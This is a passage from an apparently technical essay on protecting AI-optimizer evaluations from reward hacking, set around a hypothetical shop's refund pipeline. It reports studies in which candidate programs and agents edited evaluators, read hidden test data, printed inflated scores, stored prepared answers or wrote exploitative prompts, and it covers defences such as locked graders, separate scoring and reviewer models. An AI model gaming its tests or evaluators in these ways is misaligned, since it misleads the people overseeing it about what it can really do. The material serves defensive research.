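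Good isolation can even hide a violation. The candidate that ends each reply with a REF line reads that line back when the customer writes again. If every test request gets a new sandbox and a clean copy of the order records, the candidate never finds an earlier REF line, and its memory has no effect. In the shop, the records persist, so the memory works. To expose the violation, the owners would have to send several requests from one invented customer and keep the order records from one request to the next.

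## Keeping the evaluator out of the candidate's reach

A sandbox keeps a candidate away from real customers but not entirely away from the evaluator, which has to start the candidate, send it test requests and read its answers. A candidate can use any of these interactions to interfere with its own score. If the interference succeeds, the optimizer will treat the candidate as a good design and build on it in later rounds.

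Owners can prevent most interference with a fixed evaluation harness, in which everything that determines a score is on the trusted side. "Fixed" means that neither the optimizer nor a candidate can change the harness during a search, though the owners can still replace it between searches. For the support pipeline, the harness has four parts:

| Part | What it contains | What could happen if it were within reach |
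|---|---|---|
| Evaluator code | the program that compares refunds and replies with the right answers | it approves every refund |
| Test data | the right answers, and all held-out tasks | the candidate returns memorized answers |
| Budget | the count of evaluation runs, and the rules for repeating one | the optimizer repeats a test until it gets lucky |
| Reporting | the program that records each score | the candidate records a score of its own |

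Repeating a run is reasonable if it failed because the model provider dropped a connection. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), which tests AI agents on electrical engineering, repeats only runs that fail for such outside reasons, because repeating poor answers would turn the test into a search for the best of several attempts. A pipeline that has a 60 percent chance of handling each request correctly would pass 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6 percent of requests if it got three independent attempts at each. The trusted side therefore has to determine why a run failed, because a candidate could otherwise fake a dropped connection whenever its answer was weak.

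### Integrity and validity

A score can mislead because something interfered with it or because it measures the wrong thing. An evaluation has integrity if the reported score comes from applying the owners' scoring rules to the submitted candidate on the intended tests. It has validity if that score reflects what the owners want from the pipeline.

Let *r* be the reported score, *E*(*H*) the score that the owners' rules give candidate *H*, and *V*(*H*) the pipeline's real value to the shop, on the same scale. Then

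*r* − *V*(*H*) = [*r* − *E*(*H*)] + [*E*(*H*) − *V*(*H*)].

The first bracket is the integrity error, and the second is the validity error. A candidate creates an integrity error if it records its own score, and a validity error if it pleases customers by giving everyone the largest refund, because the evaluator then correctly applies the wrong rules. A fixed harness can remove only the integrity error. NIST, the US standards agency, says scoring functions must both capture what the people running the evaluation intend and resist subversion by the models under test.

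### Locking the evaluator, the data or both

Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured the effect of putting only part of the harness out of the agent's reach in *RewardHackingAgents*. Their agents wrote ordinary machine-learning code instead of AI pipelines. The three tasks were to predict credit risk from a table, classify small images, and label sentences as positive or negative. In each run, the agent received a fresh folder with a training script, an evaluation script and the data, and proposed edits to raise the test score.

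An agent could cheat by changing the evaluation script or by making the training script read the test data. To lock the evaluator, the researchers computed the official score with a clean copy of the evaluation code from outside the folder. To lock the data, they blocked access to test files during training, so any attempt to read them failed with an error. They compared four settings: no locks, each lock alone, and both together.

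A scripted attack tried both ways of cheating, 120 times in each setting with each of two language models. The results were the same for both models:

| What the researchers locked | Evaluator tampering succeeded (%) | Test-data leak succeeded (%) | Either succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Evaluator only | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Test data only | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

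Each lock completely blocked one kind of cheating and had no effect on the other. Every run repeated a scripted attack, so the results are weak evidence about other attacks, but they show that owners need both locks.

The researchers also checked for false alarms with a control agent that made no edits. Their detectors never flagged it for cheating. With no locks, its reported score differed from the trusted score in 7 of 120 runs with one model and 4 of 120 with the other. The detectors labeled these runs inconclusive because they found no altered evaluator and no forbidden file access.

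Atinafu and Cohen then ran two unscripted agent designs with an ordinary instruction to improve the metric. These agents tried to alter the evaluator in half of their runs and never tried to read the test data during training. Half of all runs ended with a compromised score when the evaluator was unlocked. Locking it reduced this to zero by design, because the official score no longer depended on the script that the agents could edit.

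The attempt rate of one half may reflect the mix of agent designs more than any general tendency to edit the evaluator. The two designs, "naive" and "instruction", contributed equal numbers of runs, and the rate was 0.5 with both language models. We would expect this result if one design always edited the evaluator and the other never did, but this explanation is a guess because the paper gives no separate rates for the two designs. The rate also counts every edit to the evaluation script as an attempt, including clumsy or accidental ones. The edits still mattered, since reported scores in the unlocked settings were often well above the true ones.

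The language models were TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen1.5-7B, which are small and very old by current standards. Models this weak may edit the wrong file out of confusion, whereas a current optimizer could recognize the evaluator and have better ways to raise its score. The experiment is therefore useful evidence about the locks, but not about how often current optimizers tamper.

Locking the evaluator increased the median running time of the unscripted agents by 25 to 31 percent. Using both locks added only about 2 percent for the control agent. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the extra evaluations and trusted checks that an agent's edits trigger. The added time would probably be a smaller share of the total for the support pipeline, where model calls account for most of the time and money, and comparing a refund with the right answer takes almost no time.

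Their data lock worked inside the Python process running the training script, so it could miss files the script opened through another program. The sandbox should enforce the same rule from outside the process.

### AgentDiscover and three faults in existing evaluators

Even when a candidate can't edit the evaluator or open the test files, the evaluator still has to run the candidate and interpret its output. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in how several evaluators used in earlier research did this.

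AgentDiscover searches for better programs in mathematics, biology and computer systems. Its coding agent works in a container that holds the agent's own folder and the public files for the problem. When the agent submits a candidate program, a server on the trusted side copies the program and runs the copy in a separate container, normally without network access. The evaluator's code never enters the agent's container, and the system fetches the hidden test data before any candidate exists. The agent gets back a score and a short message about its progress.

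The server also records the search in a database. The agent can query the database freely but can add to it only through a few fixed tools. The database keeps the agent's claims separate from the facts. For instance, the agent states which earlier candidates it built on, while trusted software uses the session's log to determine which ones it opened.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues moved existing benchmarks into this system and kept finding the same three faults.

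One fault was incomplete output validation, in which the evaluator gives a good score to an answer that breaks the rules of the task. In a signal-processing task, the program had to recover a clean signal from a noisy one. The evaluator never checked the length of the answer, so a candidate that returned only two data points scored 0.9259. In another task, the program had to reorder the rows of a table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier work. The evaluator never checked that the result contained the original rows, so a table of identical made-up rows scored 0.994, compared with 0.737 for the best legitimate answer. The tasks already required complete answers, so the evaluators had failed to compute the intended score, although this fault is close to a validity problem. The repaired versions check the shape, contents and completeness of each answer against trusted task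 data before scoring it.

The second fault was scoring inside a process that the candidate controls. A candidate that shares a Python process with the scoring code can replace the functions that calculate the score, or print a number that the evaluator would read as its own result. On the signal-processing task, where legitimate scores are below 1, one such candidate scored 200 million and another scored a billion. Some file formats cause the same problem because opening a file can run code stored in it. Farahbakhsh and colleagues now run the candidate in one process and calculate the score in another. Only the proposed solution passes between them, in a format limited to the expected kinds of data.

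The third fault was leakage of hidden data, which the optimizer found during its own search. The task was to spread a large model's "experts" over several processors, and the evaluator tested each plan on the next recorded workload, which was supposed to be secret. The agent couldn't open the workload file from its own container, but the programs it submitted could open it from where they ran. Candidates that read the file raised the balance score from 0.25 to 0.44. A word blocklist failed to prevent this because a program can build a file's name indirectly.

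The optimizer also found a slower way to exploit the evaluator, which returned anything a candidate printed and used the same workloads in the same order every time. Candidates printed their inputs, and later candidates contained prepared answers to them. This raised the task score to 0.201, when the best legitimate score was 0.153. Lampson described this kind of leak. In the repaired version, an empty folder replaces the private data when a candidate runs, and the optimizer no longer sees printed output or error messages. This makes debugging harder, but the optimizer can still test candidates on public data in its own container.

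The repairs also changed the comparison between optimizers on the signal-processing task:

| Optimizer | Original evaluator | Corrected evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 0.6420 | 0.7286 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.8171 | 0.7635 |
| EvoX | 0.7306 | 0.7288 |
| CORAL | 0.8229 | 0.7790 |
| AgentDiscover | 0.9259 | 0.7948 |

AgentDiscover's lead over CORAL, the next-best optimizer, shrank from 0.103 to 0.016. Some of the change may be due to chance, because the original scores for the other four optimizers came from earlier published runs and the corrected scores came from new runs.

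The corrected evaluator still has a validity error. It rewards smoothness so strongly that the true clean signal would score only 0.727, lower than the best score from each of the five optimizers. Farahbakhsh and colleagues knew this but kept the metric unchanged so their scores would stay comparable with earlier work.

### Running the tests and judging the answers separately

These faults are common. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto et al., 2026) cites an automated auditor that got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving the tasks. Many benchmarks run the agent's code and score the result in the same environment, so code that takes over the environment can also set the score.

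Their framework, SplitBench, assumes that the candidate has taken over the whole test environment, and keeps the answers and the verdict somewhere else. Applied to the support pipeline, it would work as follows:

1. The optimizer finishes its work, and SplitBench copies only the files it was supposed to change onto a clean version of the pipeline.
2. A trusted program called the Oracle, which holds the right answers, releases one test request.
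3. A small program in a fresh environment gives the request to the candidate and returns the proposed refund and the reply. It contains no answers and makes no judgment.
4. The Oracle compares the returned refund with the right one and decides whether the candidate passes.

A candidate could replace the program in the third step and return any output. But a message such as "all tests passed" would be useless, because the Oracle needs the right refund, which the candidate has to compute or guess.

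A candidate can attack the evaluator through the data it returns. In one of SplitBench's test tasks, the Oracle used a number from the candidate to decide how much memory to reserve, so a huge number could have crashed the machine. SplitBench therefore accepts only a small data record in a fixed format. If the candidate's environment crashes, runs out of time or returns malformed data, the candidate fails the test. Only a failure of the trusted infrastructure makes a run invalid, so a candidate gains nothing by faking a dropped connection.

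Houlamy and colleagues used AI agents to convert 180 of 202 tasks from two coding benchmarks, at a median cost of about $10 per task. SplitBench and the original graders agreed on 98.7 percent of attempts, so the added protection hardly changed ordinary results. The converting agents also wrote 429 attacks. The original graders accepted 230 of them. SplitBench accepted none, but the researchers had admitted only converted tasks that rejected these attacks. A better test used hostile agents that could read all the grading code but not the answers. SplitBench rejected 75 percent of their attempts. Most of the others exploited weak tests in the original tasks, and none succeeded because of a flaw in SplitBench. Weak tests are a validity problem, which the framework deliberately leaves to task writers.

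Other researchers have adopted part of this design. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on tasks where they could, for example, tamper with functions that affect the evaluation. According to Houlamy and colleagues, the benchmark's hardened setting also keeps the grader outside the sandbox and recalculates the expected answers from hidden data, but it works only for the benchmark's own tasks.

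SplitBench needs some changes before an optimizer can use it. Its test environments have no network access, and tasks that depend on a running service were among those it couldn't convert, so the shop would need to add its proxy for model calls. The agent also gets no feedback on its results in SplitBench, but an optimizer needs a score every round and can gradually learn about the hidden answers from those scores. The owners therefore still need held-out tasks that they use only at the end.

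Using a fresh environment for each test also creates the problem that hid the REF memory. But SplitBench can run several tests together as one case, so the owners could put a customer's first and second messages in the same case and start a fresh environment only for the next customer.

### Settings that the evaluator restores at run time

Some settings, such as the model settings in Agentic Harness Engineering, are hard to lock because they are in a file that the optimizer has to edit. Owners can let the optimizer edit the whole file, then restore the protected values immediately before each test.

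*Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) used this method in a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. A training run counts only if the model reaches a validation loss of 3.28 (a lower loss means better predictions on text kept out of training). The optimizer could rewrite any part of the training program. An obvious way to cheat would be to make the validation text easier or change the formula for the loss.

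When a submitted program ran, the evaluator reset the training data, the validation data and the validation sequence length, regardless of what the program contained. It also replaced the program's loss function with its own and kept the masks fixed so that the model could not use later text or other documents when making a prediction.

The search's best program was still a real improvement, finishing training in 172.68 seconds when the record was 175.2 seconds. But fixing the loss function also ruled out legitimate improvements to how the program calculates the loss. Jin and colleagues accepted this limitation and suggested that a future version could check whether a new loss function is equivalent to the original. Rice's theorem implies that no such check can be right about every possible program, though one could work for a restricted set of formulas.

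If the candidate's code keeps running in the same process after a value is reset, it may be able to change the value back, a fault that Farahbakhsh and colleagues found in other evaluators. In the support pipeline, the proxy can more safely set the temperature, reasoning effort and maximum length on every model call as it leaves the sandbox, when the candidate can no longer alter the call.

### When a fixed evaluator should change

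AgentDiscover's results also give a reason not to freeze an evaluator permanently. Researchers had used the faulty evaluators in published work, and leaving them unchanged would have preserved the faults. Someone has to be able to repair an evaluator, but it is less clear whether the optimizer should take part.

*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* describes a system, HASE, with two evaluators. The optimizer may propose edits to the local evaluator, which scores every attempt during the search. It can't change the real-world evaluator, which is outside the system, like the judge of a public leaderboard. At the end of each phase of the search, HASE sends selected solutions to the real-world evaluator and compares the two scores. HASE adds each disagreement to a mismatch set, *M*.

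If agree(*E*, *M*) is the number of cases in *M* on which a local evaluator *E* matches the real-world one, HASE can accept an edited version *E*′ only when

agree(*E*′, *M*) > agree(*E*, *M*).

The new version must also keep the required interface and still handle a set of earlier cases correctly. The optimizer's reward for an edit is proportional to the increase in agreement. While *M* is empty, the optimizer gets no reward for editing the evaluator.

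The researchers tested this rule on a problem of packing circles into a square, starting with a local evaluator that lacked important checks. The optimizer soon found a solution that scored 35.46 on the local evaluator but 0 on the real-world evaluator, because the circles broke the rules. After the first repair, the local evaluator checked for overlaps and for circles outside the square, and both evaluators scored the next solution 2.607. Later the optimizer exploited the local evaluator's tolerance, which allowed overlaps of up to 10⁻⁸ when the task allowed only 10⁻¹². A second repair fixed that, and the search then reached 2.635983, matching the best result from AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-search system.

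A second geometry problem, placing 11 points in a triangle, had a similar result. The first exploit put points outside the triangle and scored 0.027 locally, but its real score was 0. After the evaluator was repaired, the optimizer reached a valid score of 0.036. A version with the repaired evaluator but no further training of the model reached only 0.022, so the repair alone didn't produce the improvement.

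These examples make a good case for letting evaluators change. The optimizer exposed each fault by exploiting it, and a small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the repair. The local evaluator was also practical to run on every attempt, while the real-world evaluator had to judge only a few. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) makes a similar case for evaluators that are trained models. A mathematical proof grader that improved alongside the proof-writing system did better than fixed graders, with a third of the search resources. The same method produced research papers with 1.78 to 1.86 times the baseline's acceptance rate, although a panel of AI judges decided which papers to accept.

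The main weakness of HASE's rule is that it requires the two evaluators to agree only on the cases in *M*. The researchers acknowledge this, and the circle-packing run is an example: the first repaired evaluator agreed with the real-world one until the optimizer found the loose tolerance. A fault also goes undetected if HASE never sends the real-world evaluator a solution that exploits it. The reward could even encourage the optimizer to create mismatches in order to get more reward for repairing them, though the experiments show no sign of this.

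The rule also depends on a real-world evaluator that is always right. In the geometry problems, exact calculations can decide whether a solution is valid. *VeriEvolve* (2026), which compares several systems with changing evaluators, finds that all still rely on an outside standard, such as human judgment or a fixed proof checker. For the support pipeline, that standard might be an experienced employee who reviews a sample of refunds. The employee is slow and sometimes wrong, and may disagree with a colleague about the same case. If HASE treated every disagreement between the employee and the local evaluator as a fault in the evaluator, it would build the employee's mistakes into the scoring rules.

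HASE doesn't let the optimizer edit every evaluator. In a text-classification task, the evaluator only compared labels and needed no repair. In a stock-trading simulation, the researchers considered the evaluator too complex and risky to repair automatically. Much of the support pipeline's evaluator is probably also too important to leave to the optimizer, because it determines how the pipeline handles customers' money.

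The shop can get most of the benefit without giving the optimizer write access. When the employee's verdict and the evaluator's score disagree, the system can queue the case, and the optimizer can suggest an explanation. A person then writes or approves the repair between searches. The repaired evaluator then has to rescore the original pipeline and all the leading candidates, because scores from different versions aren't comparable. Otherwise, a candidate that had exploited the old fault could keep its inflated score and stay at the top of the list.

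## When an untouched evaluator rewards the wrong design

Suppose the shop has locked its evaluator, hidden its test data and isolated every candidate. The evaluator scores a candidate by how many of 100 invented customers end up satisfied. Thirty of them received damaged parcels and deserve a refund, and 27 of those will be satisfied if they get $50. Of the other 70, 28 will be satisfied with a polite refusal, but 63, including those 28, will be satisfied if they get $50. Here is how a selective candidate compares with a generous one:

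| | Selective: refunds only the 30 | Generous: refunds everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied customers | 55 | 90 |
| Refunds paid | $1,500 | $5,000 |
| Customers both satisfied and treated correctly | 55 | 27 |

The optimizer will choose the generous candidate, which scores high only because the evaluator doesn't measure what it is meant to measure. The candidate breaks none of the owners' five prohibitions, stays within the $50 cap and meets the original refund contract.

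The owners could fix this by counting a customer only if the refund decision was right and the customer was satisfied. The bottom row of the table shows that this reverses the ranking. But someone has to notice the problem first, and people have little reason to look for one when the score is 90 percent.

### The luckiest of 100 candidates

A candidate can also score well by luck. Let *s* be its score on the test requests, *μ* the average score it would get on all requests of that kind under the same rules, and *v* its real value to the shop, on the same scale. Then

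*s* − *v* = (*s* − *μ*) + (*μ* − *v*).

Adding test requests shrinks the first difference, which is due to chance, but not the second, which comes from the flawed measure. The generous candidate would still score about 90 percent on a million requests.

The effect of chance is larger than many people expect. If a pipeline handles 60 percent of requests correctly, its score on 100 test requests has a standard error of

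√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 percentage points. Now suppose the optimizer writes 100 candidates that are all exactly this good, and the evaluator scores them independently. The highest of 100 such scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true rate, so the winner will score about 72 percent. The optimizer will appear to have gained 12 points, although no candidate is better than any other.

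Testing only 10 candidates would still leave an illusory gain of about 7.5 points. Testing each of the 100 candidates on 1,000 requests would reduce the illusory gain to about 4 points, but would take ten times as much testing.

Real candidates usually resemble one another and are tested on the same requests, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. The winner's lead is therefore smaller than in this calculation, although an easy set of requests can inflate every score. The owners can get an unbiased estimate of the winner's performance by testing it on held-out requests that played no part in choosing it. If the optimizer learns the result and continues searching, those requests can no longer provide an unbiased estimate.

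### Reusing held-out tasks

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain why reuse causes trouble. If the owners choose *k* candidates before seeing any scores and test them on *n* held-out requests, the chance that any score is wrong by more than *ε* is at most

2*k* · exp(−2*ε*²*n*).

For 100 candidates, 1,000 requests and an error of 10 points, that probability is less than one in two million. But an optimizer chooses each candidate after seeing earlier scores, so its choices depend on the held-out data and the formula no longer applies.

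Scores can leak a lot of information about a test's answers. Suppose, as an extreme example, that a competitor submits 100 lists of random guesses on a test of 100 yes-or-no questions. The competitor then reverses every list that scored below half and takes a majority vote on each question. The vote will score about 79 percent on this test, but the competitor has learned nothing that would help with new questions.

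Owners can reduce the leak by revealing less about each test result. If the optimizer learns only whether each candidate passed, 20 tests can lead it to at most about a million candidates, because each sequence of results determines which candidate it tries next. With *k* set to a million, the formula still gives an error probability below half a percent. If the optimizer sees exact scores, each test has 1,001 possible results, and the number of possible candidates is about 10⁵⁷, which is far too many for the formula to guarantee anything.

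Dwork and colleagues use this counting argument in a method called SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions about the held-out data. It works especially well when nearly all the answers are the same. For example, 100 answers with at most three passes can form only 166,751 patterns. Their other method, Thresholdout, compares a candidate's training score with its held-out score. If the two are close, it reports only that they are close. If they differ, it returns a score with random noise added. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the number of held-out examples, as long as the candidates don't overfit too often.

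### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a simpler method for machine-learning competitions, whose organizers need an accurate score only for the best entry so far. If a new entry beats the best published score by more than a step size, *η*, the organizer publishes the entry's score, rounded to the nearest multiple of *η*. Otherwise the organizer repeats the old best score.

With a step of 5 points and a current best of 60, the support pipeline's optimizer would see these results:

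| Candidate's actual score | Score the optimizer sees |
|---|---|
| 62 | 60 |
| 64 | 60 |
| 66 | 65 |
| 68 | 65 |
| 73 | 75 |

The competitor with the random lists now learns almost nothing, because small differences between lists never appear. With ordinary leaderboards, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of entries, *k*. With a well-chosen step, the Ladder's error is at most proportional to

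(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3),

which hardly changes as *k* grows. Blum and Hardt also tested a version that sets its own step size. It resisted a deliberate attack with only a small bias, and on entries from a real competition it produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard.

The formal guarantee is expensive for AI pipelines. The paper's formula requires about 41,000 test requests to keep the error within 10 points with 99 percent confidence, assuming 100 candidates and a 5-point step. At the shop's limit of 12 cents per request, testing each candidate would cost up to $4,900. Competitors in the original setting submitted lists of answers, which cost almost nothing to score. The formula gives a worst-case bound, so a smaller test set may work well in practice, but the shop would have no proof that it does.

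The Ladder also leaks some information whenever it publishes a new best score. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that exploits this, and proposes publishing an estimate from randomly resampled data instead. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) presents a randomized version of the Ladder with a better guarantee. Coarse scores also keep the optimizer from building on improvements smaller than the step. The shop could let the optimizer see exact scores on its search tasks and use the Ladder only for the held-out ones.

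### An acceptance rule with a guarantee

The owners also need to decide whether a candidate's measured improvement is large enough to justify replacing the current pipeline. HarnessX's two-attempt rule was not sensitive enough for this. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that accounts for measurement error.

The rule uses three estimates from a validation set:

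- *Z* is the current pipeline's failure rate.
- *L* is how much the candidate raises the overall average score by doing better where the current pipeline fails.
- *D* is the average size of the change, up or down, where the current pipeline succeeds.

The owners set a minimum *τ* for *L* and a maximum *δ* for *D*. If *ε*_L, *ε*_D and *ε*_Z are the largest likely errors in the three estimates, the gate accepts a candidate only when *L* ≥ *τ*, *D* ≤ *δ* and

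Δ = *τ* − *ε*_L − (1 − *Z* + *ε*_Z)(*δ* + *ε*_D) > 0.

The last term treats every change to a previously successful task as a loss. Δ is therefore a cautious estimate of the overall gain.

Suppose the support pipeline fails on 40 percent of requests, and the owners allow an average change of 5 points on the rest. If the likely errors are 2 points for *L*, 2 for *D* and 3 for *Z*, the subtracted terms add up to

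0.02 + 0.63 × 0.07 ≈ 0.064.

A minimum *τ* of 6 points would be too low, but a minimum of 8 guarantees a gain of about 1.6 points. A candidate could reach 8 points by fixing a fifth of the current failures.

Cai and colleagues prove that the gate has at most a small, known probability of adopting a candidate whose true gain is below Δ. They also prove that the guaranteed gains add up over a series of adopted versions, even though each version depends on the previous ones. The owners have to collect new reference data after each adoption, because the old data describe a pipeline that is no longer in use.

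Because of this caution, the rule can't confirm further improvement once the average score reaches a ceiling. If the pipeline fails on only 5 percent of requests and the allowed change is still 5 points, the ceiling is 95.25 percent, and measurement error lowers it further. An alternative rule in the same paper uses each candidate's actual losses instead of the worst case, and can confirm improvements above the ceiling.

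The theorem holds for any score between 0 and 1, including one that measures the wrong thing. If the shop moves from the selective candidate to the generous one, 35 of the 45 dissatisfied customers become satisfied and nobody becomes dissatisfied. *L* is then 35 points and *D* is 0, so the rule easily accepts the generous candidate. Statistical rules help the owners avoid accepting a candidate that scored well by chance, but the owners need some other measure to discover that satisfaction was the wrong goal.

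### Public and private tasks

One way to look for a flawed measure is to let the optimizer work on an easily computed public score, then check the result against a more realistic private score. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) report two such studies in an appendix to *SpecBench* that reprints their earlier paper, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*. The main part of *SpecBench* describes a different benchmark.

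In the earlier study, three models each spent 100 steps improving programs. On 43 KernelBench tasks, they tried to speed up small programs that run on graphics processors. The public score was the speed of the program alone, and the private score was the speed of training a whole AI model that used it. On 10 tasks from ALE-Bench, a set of scheduling, packing and similar problems, the public score came from a few test cases and the private score from the full set.

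The researchers counted a task as reward hacking when the public score improved but the private score didn't. The hacking rate is the share of tasks on which this happened. The hacking gap is the public improvement minus the private improvement, each measured relative to the starting program.

| Model | KernelBench: rate (%) | KernelBench: gap | ALE-Bench: rate (%) | ALE-Bench: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
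| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 0.77 | 43.3 | 2.24 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5 | 0.96 | 55.7 | 1.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0 | 0.70 | 33.3 | 0.83 |

The models rank differently on the two measures. On KernelBench, GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate but the largest gap. The ALE-Bench figures are uncertain. Gemini's rate, for instance, has a margin of 19 points either way.

These rates probably overstate deliberate cheating. A small program may really be faster without noticeably speeding up the training of a whole model, especially if it accounts for little of the total time. Any result at or below the original speed counted as hacking, so random variation in timing would put many harmless programs in that category. The pipeline's owner has the same practical problem either way, because the improvement in the public score didn't carry over to training the whole model.

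The problem grew as the search continued. The gap between the public and private success rates on KernelBench tasks rose from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. The paper's abstract calls these figures reward hacking rates, but the results section defines them as this gap.

Zhao and colleagues also had the models review their own search history for signs of exploitation. If a model found any, its warning went into the next prompts.

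| When the model reviewed its search | KernelBench hacking rate (%) | ALE-Bench hacking rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5 | 44.1 |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6 | 39.8 |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9 | 53.6 |
| After each new best public score | 59.1 | 64.8 |

Reviewing 15 percent of steps helped but reviewing 10 or 20 percent didn't, which is hard to explain and may be luck. Reviewing each new best score makes more sense, and it reduced hacking on KernelBench by 19 points, but hacking on ALE-Bench rose by 21 points. Self-criticism doesn't look like a reliable remedy, at least with these models from late 2025.

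### What the search throws away

The newer benchmark in *SpecBench* contains 30 larger programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The public tests check one feature at a time, and the private tests combine the same features without adding new requirements. Every model could get a nearly perfect score on the public tests, but the private scores were often much lower.

In one run, the optimizer had to write a C compiler. It produced a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 percent of the public tests and 43 percent of the private ones. A later candidate, which contained a 2,900-line table of prepared answers to the public tests, passed 97 percent of the public tests and none of the private ones. The selection rule worked correctly, but it kept this candidate and discarded the genuine compiler, which was a fairly good design.

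Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, a program handled each feature separately and failed when a task combined them. One database program passed all the public tests but only 35 percent of the private ones. The support pipeline could have the same fault if each test request had only one problem. It might then give a useless answer to a customer whose parcel was both late and damaged.

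Adding combined cases to the public tests helped on some tasks but not others. The gap between public and private test scores fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. Owners should therefore keep private tests even after they improve the public ones.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in earlier ALE-Bench runs that were rescored on private tests. Two of the four optimizers overfitted on at least 30 percent of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610, although ShinkaEvolve's public score had improved. The comparison covers only 30 pairs of runs and problems, so it doesn't establish which optimizer overfits more in general.

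Optimizing against a score doesn't always make reward hacking worse. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly rewrote their own pipelines and kept the versions with the best scores. The rate of reward hacking fell across successive versions when the researchers tested them on KernelBench tasks, which weren't used for selection. They don't know which rewrites caused the decline. Both this finding and that of Zhao and colleagues can be right, because the researchers here measured the behavior of agents that the search produced, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured programs that a search had optimized directly.

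### Vesper's second agent

Private tests reveal that a candidate has a problem, but they often don't show what the problem is. Someone can also read the candidate. Any programmer who opened the file would easily spot the table of prepared answers or an instruction to refund everyone. But an optimizer may write hundreds of candidates, so researchers have used other models to read them.

Ishibashi and colleagues built such a reviewer into Vesper, their system for discovering algorithms. After the evaluator scores a program, a second agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper removes suspected exploits from the pool of programs that later candidates build on, so a program with a falsely high score can't dominate the search.

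The test task was to pack 26 circles into a square, where the score is the sum of the radii. The reviewer was always GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, a small model. When the larger GPT-5.2-Codex wrote the programs, the reviewer flagged 16.6 percent of them in the setup where the optimizer could search a database of past attempts, and 7.8 percent in the setup where it could not. Each figure averages only two runs, so the difference could be chance. When the small model wrote the programs, the reviewer flagged none.

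Without the reviewer, the larger model's search reported scores above 10 billion. These are plainly impossible, because the circles' total area can't exceed the area of the square, which limits the sum of the radii to

√(26/π) ≈ 2.88.

The paper says that detection improved the results with the larger model, but its own table doesn't support this:

| Model writing the programs | Past attempts available | Best valid score with reviewer | Best valid score without reviewer |
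|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | yes | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | no | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

For the searches without a reviewer, the researchers ignored any score above 3 when they picked the best result. This did at least as well as using a reviewer in every setup, partly because the reviewer used up some of the fixed token budget. When the owners know which scores are impossible, a one-line limit uses fewer tokens than a reviewing agent. The limit wouldn't catch smaller exploits, such as circles that overlap by a tiny amount, and no such limit exists for customer satisfaction.

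Ishibashi and colleagues don't measure how often the reviewer was right, so it may have flagged legitimate programs and missed some exploits. They conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often. The small model's scores fit this claim because they stayed in the possible range even without a reviewer, but two models and one problem are weak evidence for a general rule.

*EvilGenie* (2025) gives better evidence that a model can recognize exploits. It tests coding agents on problems where they can easily write in the expected answers or edit the test files, and it checks several ways of detecting this against human review. A model acting as judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and held-out tests added little. Those exploits are easy to recognize from the code, but a reviewer can't tell that anything is wrong with the generous refund policy without knowing what the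 shop wants.

### Exploits that the prompt states openly

When the optimizer changes prompts, its strategy may be written there in plain language. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested this with GEPA, the prompt optimizer. Frontier models rewrote the system prompt for a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in three settings with deliberately flawed rewards:

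- In Hinted MMLU, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and the model earned the reward for giving that answer.
- In Targeted Sycophancy, users asked about delusional ideas. The model earned the reward for agreeing with users who trusted AI and for answering skeptical users sensibly.
- In Word Chain, the model had to link two words through common phrases and criticize its own answer. The grader read the criticism, so honest criticism could lower the score.

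Targeted Sycophancy is the closest to the shop's problem, because the reward depends on pleasing the customer.

In Hinted MMLU, the optimizer's best prompts for the six kinds of hint made the model choose the hinted wrong answer in 94 to 100 percent of cases. One of these prompts instructed the model to select any option marked with a black square and ignore the question. In Word Chain, optimized prompts led the model to withhold honest criticism in 47 percent of responses on average.

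A monitoring model then read the prompts and judged whether they stated the exploit. Its recall is the share of exploiting responses for which it found the exploit in the prompt. The table shows what it flagged across all the prompts, including those that caused little exploitation:

| Setting | Prompts flagged (%) | Flagged prompts that caused exploitation at least 40% of the time (%) | Prompts with little exploitation that the monitor flagged |
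|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | 95.4 | 85 | 30 of 56 |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 41.9 | 78 | 2 of 47 |
| Word Chain | 31.3 | 87 | 2 of 39 |

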